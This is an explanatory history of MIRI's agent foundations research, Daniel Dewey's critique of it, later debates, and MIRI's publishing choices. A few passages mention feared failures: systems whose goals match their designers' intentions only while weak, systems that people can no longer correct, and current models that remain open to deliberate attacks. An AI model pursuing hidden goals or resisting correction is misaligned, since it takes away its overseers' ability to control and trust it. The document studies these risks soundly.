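Several professors took up corrigibility and value learning, but few took up MIRI's core agenda, highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, argued in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) that HRAD would probably not help anyone build safe AI. One of his reasons was that so few AI researchers advocated it. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and expected parts of it to turn out wrong.

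### The case Dewey was answering

Dewey began with the most convincing argument for HRAD he could find:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people won't be able to step in once some systems are capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe.
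4. Designers therefore need such an account before they build the system.

The argument is that HRAD is basic science, like the work of Maxwell or Turing, which turned out to matter in ways few people could have foreseen. This argument doesn't depend on any particular failure.

Nate Soares of MIRI called this a decent summary but softened the third step. He meant small early decisions that make a system very hard to align later. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C language with a special character instead of storing the string's length, which still causes security holes in programs. Soares thought a seriously flawed AI design would most likely either not work or be misaligned in ways its developers could see but not fix in time.

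He also said that MIRI did have particular failures in mind, such as a goal that matches the designers' intentions only while the system is weak. Dewey asked which failures a given HRAD topic would prevent. Soares replied that a problem usually had no simple link to a single failure, and that a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, should help with many failures. That may well be true of basic research, but it gave Dewey little to check.

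### From 25% to 10%

Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying, and that people should worry about an advanced system if nobody can explain what it is doing. He doubted that HRAD would provide that explanation. He took its aim to be a set of axioms that fully describes some part of reasoning, and he knew of no case where such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor were the closest examples, and the best he could say for them was that two accomplished machine learning researchers found AIXI a useful source of inspiration.

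A practical system would also have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose whatever made the ideal attractive. Someone could call a neural network a rough version of Solomonoff's predictor because it predicts its next input, and still learn nothing about how the network works or when it will fail.

Soares thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as tree search and a preference for simple hypotheses. He preferred the example of Bayesian probability, which researchers use to justify methods that only approximate it. Another commenter suggested temporal logic, which engineers use to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". This is a good answer to the demand for a complete description, because temporal logic helps people design programs whose parts run at the same time even though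 it describes only some of what a program should do. However, engineers write those programs line by line, which nobody does with a trained network's reasoning.

Another complaint was that HRAD had no way to learn from experiments. Dewey was more hopeful, pointing out that the Go program AlphaGo has to estimate the results of calculations too long to carry out, which is a kind of logical uncertainty, so HRAD might help explain how such programs fail. Later, in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a serious weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by training an adversary that regularly beat it. Their work was experimental and used no theory of logical uncertainty.

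Dewey gave HRAD roughly a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. After taking the lack of advocates into account, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they did little other alignment research. Once he allowed for other research, the figure fell to about 10%.

He was mainly thinking of Paul Christiano's research, which aimed to train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and to check with people when unsure. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. One commenter worried that this approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because he was already writing code for it, and that MIRI's would run into many of the same problems.

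Even at 10%, Dewey wanted somebody to do the work, and he gave weight to the optimism of MIRI's researchers. The LessWrong post *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, which discussed his essay, quoted a related argument that MIRI's research was useful because it relied on assumptions no other group was exploring.

### What silence can show

Dewey expected good basic science of AI to win over a reasonable number of AI researchers, even if its style was unfamiliar. He accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style explained some of the lack of interest, but he doubted that they explained most of it. In the 2016 review, the reviewers had generally described MIRI's papers accurately, and in several cases some had found the work novel and impressive, which would have been less likely if they were prejudiced. He had also talked with the technical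 advisers at length and believed their views came from technical knowledge. Finally, value learning and corrigibility had also come from MIRI, and they had found academic support.

The accurate reviews show that reviewers read the papers fairly once Open Philanthropy asked them to, but not why so few researchers read them unprompted. One commenter, who had worked in machine learning for four years, thought we could infer little from the field's reaction because the work was "just not on people's radar". The success of the other topics is better evidence. Those topics were also associated with MIRI, so their success counts against simple prejudice as the explanation. It doesn't count against poor fit, because Stuart Russell's group could restate those topics using tools it already had.

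Another commenter noted that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment, and so might share a blind spot. Someone replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better. But he was also the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's topics, so he is a poor example of someone who understood the work and rejected it.

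Dewey then acknowledged that he was "pretty sure" MIRI's decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, even though it had few advocates among philosophers. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for this. He didn't excuse HRAD's lack of advocates in the same way. A very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated the decision theory and thought well of it, and he hadn't heard good objections to it, but he had no comparable evidence that HRAD was good AI research.

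These beliefs are consistent, but they weaken Dewey's argument from silence. Decision theory is on his list of HRAD topics, so he thought a field had overlooked good work in one part of the agenda. Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem since 1969. If they could miss an advance on it, machine learning researchers could more easily miss one on questions that hardly any of them studied.

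His evidence about the philosophers has also weakened, because Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have since published objections to functional decision theory. If those objections are right, philosophers had good reasons for their lack of interest, and the awkward comparison no longer holds. But *The Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of the theory in 2020, so the philosophers' verdict is less clear than either reading suggests.

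Dewey's figures suggest he gave the lack of advocates only modest weight. Lowering the probability that the work is useful from 25% to 20% changes the odds from 1:3 to 1:4. That adjustment is right if useful work is three-quarters as likely as useless work to have no advocates. For example, if 95% of useless agendas have none, about 71% of useful ones have none either. Someone who believes this can count the lack of advocates slightly against HRAD and still think philosophers missed something good. The percentages were rough guesses, so the calculation shows only that the two beliefs are compatible.

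It seems fairer to count the opinions of people who have studied the work and largely ignore the silence of those who haven't, as Dewey did for the philosophers. For HRAD, that means giving most weight to his advisers and the 2016 reviewers, who were mostly unimpressed. It also means counting the reviewer who admired the theorem-proving paper and the machine learning researcher who praised logical induction. The general lack of advocates adds little to this evidence.

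### Is rationality more like momentum or like fitness?

Dewey's doubts about axioms depend partly on what sort of thing intelligence is. In 2018 Richard Ngo, who had just joined DeepMind, raised this question on LessWrong by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for a particular organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment.

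Ngo thought many people on LessWrong treated rationality as something like momentum, an attitude he called realism about rationality. This attitude makes it natural to expect an ideal decision theory or a simple and powerful theory of intelligence in general, and to see contradictory preferences as a serious defect even when they do no visible harm. Ngo was sceptical of these ideas, partly because human minds and neural networks are both so messy, but he didn't say they were all false.

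One commenter replied that a messy brain doesn't rule out a simple theory. A full explanation of how birds fly is very complicated, but engineers can build aircraft without it. Another commenter thought that better algorithms tend to be more complicated. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and the faster methods, which take about n^2.8 or n^2.4, are progressively harder to describe. If the same is true of thinking, the most capable minds may be the hardest to explain with a theory.

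Abram Demski of MIRI objected that the question misrepresented his reasons for doing the research. He didn't believe in one true rationality or decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what words such as "agency" describe, and he thought AI safety had little hope while people were this confused. He was happy to say that rationality is more like fitness, but he argued that biologists should still want to discover evolution even if they can never calculate an animal's fitness exactly.

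Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, answered that engineers can build on precise theories in a way they can't build on imprecise ones. GPS relies on relativity, for example, but he could think of no comparable technology that came from a better mathematical understanding of what makes particular animals evolutionarily fit. He argued that researchers who want safe AI should study the systems people are building, just as researchers who want to know how antidepressants work should study the drugs' effects on animals.

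Ngo later accepted much of Demski's objection. He still thought MIRI was wrong to study the limit of perfect rationality, which might make no more sense than "perfect fitness". Demski replied that MIRI had inherited the ideal from older theories and was trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction supports his reply, since a computer can run it in principle. But it is far too slow to use, so Ngo's doubt about starting from the ideal remains reasonable.

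### Four cases for the research

Issa Rice tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. He described three arguments for the research in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020). *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) added a more modest one.

| Case | What HRAD would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insights useful for safety, with no claim that they matter most | The insights might also speed up progress towards dangerous AI |
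| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even without a precise theory | Vague theories may say little about real systems, and other research also reduces confusion |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from scratch | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly what any given agent will do | The same objections apply, and the aim is more ambitious |

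Of the last two cases, prediction requires the more general theory, one that works for every system, including a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. Precise specification only requires a theory that lets people understand at least one advanced system, which they can build however they like.

Much of the argument is about how widely a theory can be applied. Shah worried that HRAD has to affect advanced AI through machine learning, and that only a precise theory stays reliable over two such steps. David Manheim instead thought a precise theory is useful because people can tell how much accuracy they lose as they move away from it. Economists, for instance, still use the unrealistic model of rational consumers because they have some idea of how wrong it is.

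Rice also wrote out the logic of the dispute. HRAD deserves top priority if

A and (B or (C and D) or E).

A means that research on making machine learning safe won't be enough. B means that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align AI. C means that a precise theory exists, D that it would help, and E that people can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. Defenders need only one of the three options in the brackets, so refuting the idea of a precise theory doesn't settle the matter. But they always need A, because if machine learning research can align advanced AI by itself, HRAD isn't the top priority even if all its theorems are useful. The argument therefore depends at least as much on the prospects of machine learning safety research as on those of MIRI's research.

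In their replies, HRAD's supporters defended different things. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought deconfusion and precise specification were about right, but doubted that anyone could have a theory of arbitrary agents by the time advanced AI arrived. John Wentworth was working towards such a theory and expected to find it. He later explained that he meant "prediction" in the sense that statistical mechanics predicts the behaviour of a gas without following every particle.

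Vanessa Kosoy thought Wentworth's goal was too ambitious because working out what arbitrary code will do is almost always impractical. She wanted a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm proved to be aligned. Failing that, she would accept a proof for an impractical algorithm and good reasons to think a practical one would behave similarly. Shah was more optimistic about these plans because they concerned the system people would eventually build. Critics of HRAD could therefore support theoretical work if they saw how its theorems would apply directly to that system.

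### What ten years of deep learning have settled

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed, more strongly than on any other point, that MIRI's work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that condition looks much more likely to be met. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes exponential growth in capabilities and says that AI is starting to speed up its own development. The systems behind this growth are neural networks trained on human text, and then with feedback and rewards. Developers built them without needing a theory of logical uncertainty or counterfactuals.

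Some of the field's founders agree. Vladimir Slepnev, whose 2011 model began the work on robust cooperation, wrote in 2026 that agent foundations has little to do with aligning the AI systems now in development. He values it as mathematics and philosophy and dislikes it when people oversell it.

It is less clear how well Dewey's preferred alternative has done. Today's models learned a great deal from human reasoning, as he hoped. But developers now also train them heavily on whether their final answers are right, which can reward steps that no person has approved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, but that the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes and models are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

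This is evidence against the view that nobody can make useful progress on alignment without HRAD. It doesn't test MIRI's main fear, which is about systems people can no longer correct. Dewey himself accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems.

Ngo has changed his position since 2018. He dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, then took it up himself around 2024. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) accepts that people have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He argues that this vindicates a prediction about how AI would develop, but not the decision to base safety research on the same methods. In his view, alignment researchers who worked on current systems did a great deal to make AI more capable, and the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of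 its meaning.

Dewey's comparison left out this downside. But deeper theory could also make AI more capable. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, stopped working on decision theory because of this worry.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that theory often has to come after engineering, as thermodynamics came long after the steam engine. Another replied that Joseph Black's research on heat had made James Watt's improved engine possible. The example supports a middle position, since Black was an experimenter who worked closely with an engineer. Few agent foundations researchers have worked that closely with the people who train large models.

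In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues instead that Open Philanthropy had badly mistaken views about when advanced AI would arrive, and that these views controlled its funding. But if advanced AI was coming sooner than Open Philanthropy expected, the advisers' objection is stronger, because HRAD had less time to mature than they had assumed.

### Theorems about what capable agents must know

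Dewey said that a successful application to a real system would be most likely to change his mind. Since then, one line of theory has come closer to such an application. In a 2024 ICLR paper, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Their 2025 ICML paper with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, *General agents contain world models*, proves a related theorem about agents that can reach many different goals.

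The 2025 proof shows how to recover the agent's model from its choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. She has the agent press the lever 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most 30 times or having it open more than 30 times. A competent agent will choose the likelier goal. She then repeats the offer with other cut-off numbers. If the agent switches goals at about 30, the chance that a press opens the door must be about 30%. She can do the same for every action in every situation.

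The estimates become more accurate as the agent gets better at reaching its goals and as the goals involve more steps. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of each action need not have learned such a model. The researchers also tried the method on agents in a small simulated world, and it worked fairly well even when the agents were bad at some goals.

The idea comes partly from outside the forums. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and Wentworth posted a repaired version of their theorem on LessWrong in 2021. But the 2025 result is a small example of what Wentworth wanted from a theory of agents, because it applies to any agent that is competent enough, however it was built. It also avoids Kosoy's objection about arbitrary code, since it assumes the agent is competent at a broad range of goals.

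The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully. It shows that an agent's choices reveal a model, but doesn't locate that model inside a neural network or identify the agent's goals. So far it has explained little about the behaviour of large language models.

Decision theory offers a case that does involve a large model. When Kimi K2.6 learned to defect against copies of itself, it behaved much as one would expect from the 2021 analysis of Newcomb-like problems by James Bell and colleagues. The researchers who trained it had intended this effect, so the theory was not the only way to predict it. The analysis needed a clear account of what happens when an agent's rewards depend on its general policy, not an ideal theory of rationality. This is closer to the deconfusion Demski was defending than to the complete axioms Dewey doubted.

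## How MIRI's publishing and funding decisions shaped the outcome

A lack of advocates is stronger evidence against a body of work when other researchers have had a good chance to read it. MIRI's decisions partly determined how good that chance was. It sought academic readers until about 2016 and then largely stopped. It chose to write fewer papers, and in 2018 it decided to keep most of its new research private. In 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team.

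### Where MIRI published

MIRI's publications page lists 50 works under the years 2014 to 2017. Of these, 26 eventually appeared at a conference or workshop, in a journal, or in a book.

| Venue | Pieces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| UAI | 2 | The grain of truth problem; interrupting an agent during training |
| Conferences on logic and rationality (ITP, LORI, TARK) | 3 | The theorem-proving paper; reflective oracles; logical induction |
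| Artificial General Intelligence, a small specialist conference | 4 | A short version of "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" |
| AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society | 1 | A critique of the Berkeley approach to corrigibility |
| Workshops at AAAI and IJCAI | 7 | Corrigibility; robust cooperation; quantilizers |
| Journals | 7 | "Cheating Death in Damascus" |
| Books | 2 | The 2014 research agenda |

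None of the 50 appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The first paper on the list from any of these conferences appeared at NeurIPS in 2018. In it, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer what an irrational agent wants. That is a problem in value learning, which already had academic supporters.

The other 24 pieces are preprints, technical reports and short notes, though a few have shorter versions elsewhere on the list. MIRI often released a report first and edited it for a conference later. For example, according to MIRI's revision history, a report on logical uncertainty from October 2015 became a paper for the Artificial General Intelligence conference the following June.

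Journals took years to publish the three articles on agent foundations. The other four of the seven articles date from 2014 and concern other subjects, such as predictions about AI and the selection of embryos. Andrew Critch's paper on cooperation between bounded programs appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2019. "Cheating Death in Damascus" took from 2017 to 2020 to be published, and Vanessa Kosoy's work on optimal estimators, first released in 2016, was still awaiting publication in 2020.

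MIRI's staff intended different papers for different readers. Of the results they sent Open Philanthropy in 2016, they thought only the grain of truth paper, which the review left out, had been prepared for academic publication. They expected "Logical Induction" both to matter for alignment and to attract academic collaborators. They considered Kosoy's optimal estimators useful for their own research but not for reaching academics, which looks like a misjudgment now that Kosoy has published at COLT. They also argued that a nonprofit exists to do work that neither company profits nor academic careers reward, so chasing publications for their own sake would defeat its purpose.

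### Courting academics, then writing less

MIRI had contact with academic researchers in 2016. According to its *2016 in review* (2017), it ran a month-long colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, featuring 18 talks by Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, Francesca Rossi and others. It also held a seminar for Berkeley graduate students, and Critch spoke on logical induction at Princeton, Harvard and MIT.

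The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity awarded MIRI $75,000 for a project on corrigibility with Russell, a senior academic, and a new postdoc at Berkeley. MIRI couldn't fill the post in time, and the project fell through. Russell then received a large grant from Open Philanthropy to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies corrigibility among other problems. Corrigibility therefore kept its academic supporters, but MIRI missed the chance to work with a postdoc who would have known both groups and might have introduced Russell's group to MIRI's other problems.

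In October 2016 MIRI took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI, 2016). Asked about the institute's biggest mistake of the past year, Nate Soares answered that it had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. He thought it had been important to get "Logical Induction" right, but that the team could have written less, and faster. In the same session, Jessica Taylor said that most AI researchers usually ask how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome, while MIRI asked how one would achieve it in principle, given unlimited computing power or some other capability that nobody yet has.

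MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017, although Open Philanthropy had complained only a month earlier that MIRI had too little contact with academia. By March 2017, MIRI had lowered the priority of both paper-writing and academic outreach events. It already had more results than it could write up. MIRI acknowledged in *2015 in review* (2016) that some of its 2015 findings had come out only in 2016 or not at all, and it had a further backlog in decision theory.

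MIRI could make this choice because its income didn't depend on a publication record the way an academic career does. It raised $2,285,200 from 571 funders in 2016, 44% more than the year before. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 was about 22% of the total. Some donors may have preferred unconventional work. The donor guide *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* called MIRI's announced shift towards the machine learning literature a mistake. It described MIRI's agent foundations research as irreplaceable, because few people elsewhere would produce it, but said outsiders would find its quality hard to judge.

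### The decision to keep research private

In November 2018, two weeks after Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant finished their posts on embedded agency, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) that the institute would now keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

One reason was the fear of helping others build dangerous AI. Soares explained it with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. This keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Soares thought that if MIRI's insights were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. He thought it was very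 hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would produce, because new uses might appear five or ten years later.

He also thought privacy would help the researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas they hadn't yet checked for dangerous consequences. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. These reports are their own impressions, and retreats also remove many other distractions.

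Another reason was that explaining half-formed ideas takes effort, and Soares doubted that many people would benefit. He often met readers of MIRI's papers who had badly misunderstood why the institute did the research. He also complained that AI had no venue for papers whose main achievement is making their authors less confused.

These reasons partly conflict. If other researchers could do little with MIRI's unfinished ideas, publishing them was unlikely to speed up AI soon. The worry about capabilities therefore applies mainly to the long run, and Soares acknowledged that it mattered less if advanced AI was close.

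### What the policy cost

Soares expected the drawbacks to be substantial. He said MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get advice from scholars elsewhere, help others working on the same problems, and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, but he expected most of the other drawbacks to affect MIRI in full.

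MIRI kept recruiting during this period. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three more research staff since the 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, and MIRI expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But the new programme mainly needed engineers who would work at MIRI. Graduate students elsewhere couldn't extend or cite results they couldn't see, and professors couldn't set them as thesis topics. The policy therefore made it much harder for MIRI's new work to find an academic sponsor.

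The policy explains less about agent foundations than it might seem to, though. It most affected a separate programme, which sought more transparent alternatives to the training methods behind modern AI. Demski and Garrabrant still released *Embedded Agency* as a preprint in 2019, and Garrabrant released two more preprints in 2021. MIRI's output had also begun to fall before 2018. Its list has 17 pieces for 2014, 14 for 2015, 12 for 2016, 7 for 2017, 2 for 2018, 3 for 2019, and 3 for 2020 and 2021 together. The early totals exaggerate the decline because they include many brief reports, but MIRI had clearly chosen to write less before it decided to write in private.

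In December 2020 Soares concluded that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI had withheld the technical details, so other researchers could learn little from the failure.

### The case for publishing on a forum

Forum posts, unlike private research, are open to anyone. Their advocates see posting as a faster and more complete way to publish than a conference paper. The journal delays are evidence that posting is faster. Posts also have no page limit, whereas the conference version of "Logical Induction" had no room for the proofs.

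Feedback can be good, as it was for LaVictoire and others working on robust cooperation, and it arrives before a paper is ready to submit. Writing for strangers can also wear researchers down. Soares told MIRI's staff to pursue the directions they found most compelling, even in their public work, and to worry less about making their ideas persuasive or easy to defend.

MIRI treated forum posts as research output in their own right. In *2017 in review* (2018), it scored its progress on robust delegation at 4, having predicted a 1. Its evidence included Garrabrant's "Goodhart Taxonomy", a post on how measures stop tracking goals, which David Manheim helped turn into a preprint the following year.

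Some newcomers share the forum's low opinion of academic incentives. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post by a former trader, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers and argues that people wrote the vast majority of them to advance their careers, not to make AI safer. This claim is an impression rather than a measurement, but forum authors feared the same would happen to their own work if they wrote for reviewers.

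### The case against

The same database shows how forum work is overlooked. Its creator began with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude read the roughly 3,000 that were clearly about AI safety. Forum posts seldom appear in such citation networks, so the method misses most of them, as the creator acknowledges. Literature reviews can also exclude them by design. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research and lists its omission of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a limitation. A student who starts from such a review will learn about embedded agency only if a peer-reviewed paper has also covered it.

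Forum readers can also share blind spots. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. They saw a risk that its close networks and shared jargon would make its members think alike. The 2026 paper recommends that researchers publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them. Forum posts already meet part of this standard, because anyone can read them, but they often lack a reader who knows the neighbouring field and has agreed to check the proof. The 2016 reviewers of MIRI's paper on unbounded delays were such readers.

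The damage to careers may last longest, because universities hire and promote people largely on their publications. ICLR adds to the problem by limiting papers that have no author qualified to review. Someone who publishes only on a forum never gains that qualification, so they can't offer it to students or co-authors later. This helps explain how a problem can go without sponsors for a long time even if nobody is hostile to it, because the people who know it best don't become professors.

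### Counting posts and preprints

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared 2,138 Alignment Forum posts with 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv. They used a language model for scientific text to convert each item's title and abstract into numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the items into five groups, and the researchers chose the groups' names after looking at the authors and common words.

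| Group | Items | Usual outlet | Most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Forum | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Forum | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29) |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | arXiv | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14) |
| Agent alignment (mostly reinforcement learning) | 567 | arXiv | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29) |
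| AI governance | 383 | Forum | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11) |

Four of the five most prolific authors in agent alignment were professors at Berkeley (Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Russell), while none of the top five in alignment foundations was a professor. The alignment foundations five also wrote up to 45% of the items in their group, compared with up to 29% for the top five in agent alignment. Depending on so few people makes a field vulnerable if one or two of them leave.

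The study is better evidence of who wrote what than of how much research each outlet published, because a forum post may be a few paragraphs long. The group sizes are approximate, since they add up to 3,201, more than the two sources contain. The researchers chose to look for five groups, and they accept that this choice was partly subjective.

The total for arXiv also depends on what counts as alignment. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent preprints, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. This added 4,621 papers, after which preprints outnumbered forum posts by about five to two. But given one alignment paper and one other AI paper that alignment researchers had cited, the classifier ranked the alignment paper higher only about three times in four. Preprints, like forum posts, aren't peer-reviewed, so comparing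 the two can't show how often forum authors submitted work to conferences.

*Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey by Jacques Thibodeau and others in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research.

### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time.

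MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with money donors had given specifically for it. They decided a complete separation made the most sense, and praised the team for "some stellar work over the years".

According to the announcement, the two founders lost confidence because of time, not the quality of the mathematics. The team's own backers now shared much of the doubt that Open Philanthropy's advisers had expressed in 2016.

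"Sponsored" here means the institute's leaders supported the team, which differs from academic sponsorship. A tenured professor can keep working on an unfashionable problem after funders lose interest, and former students may continue the work at other universities. MIRI's team depended on two people at one nonprofit. The seven publications that MIRI lists for 2024 and 2025 all concern AI governance or the limits of AI evaluations.

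Independent researchers must find their own funding, usually as grants for particular projects. Kosoy's recent grants show that funders outside MIRI will pay for this kind of theory.

### Conferences outside MIRI

Some of the community that had formed around MIRI now meets at conferences run by Iliad, an organisation devoted to the mathematics of alignment. Its main conference began in the summer of 2024. The second, called ODYSSEY, drew more than 100 researchers. Iliad listed Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, Critch, John Wentworth and Richard Ngo among the attendees. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at the third, in Berkeley in August 2026, with free tickets and help with travel costs for those who needed it.

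A smaller series focuses on agent foundations. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for its third conference, to be held at Carnegie Mellon University from 2 to 6 March 2026. They planned for about 35 attendees, and the topics included decision theory, logical induction, world-models and bounded optimality, which is the study of the best an agent can do with limited computing power. By comparison, 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019. Attendance is only a rough guide to a field's size, but agent foundations is clearly still very small.

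There are also new employers. Resolution, an organisation formerly called Sequent, was recruiting for agent foundations research in 2026.

Iliad's conferences restore some of what the field lost in 2024, such as regular contact with peers and a place for newcomers to meet them, but they do less for an academic career. The main conference is an unconference, where participants propose and lead their own sessions, so speakers get immediate feedback without having to pass peer review. The smaller conference, held at Carnegie Mellon, at least puts agent foundations researchers on the same campus as Vincent Conitzer's lab, where students can already work on related questions for a degree.
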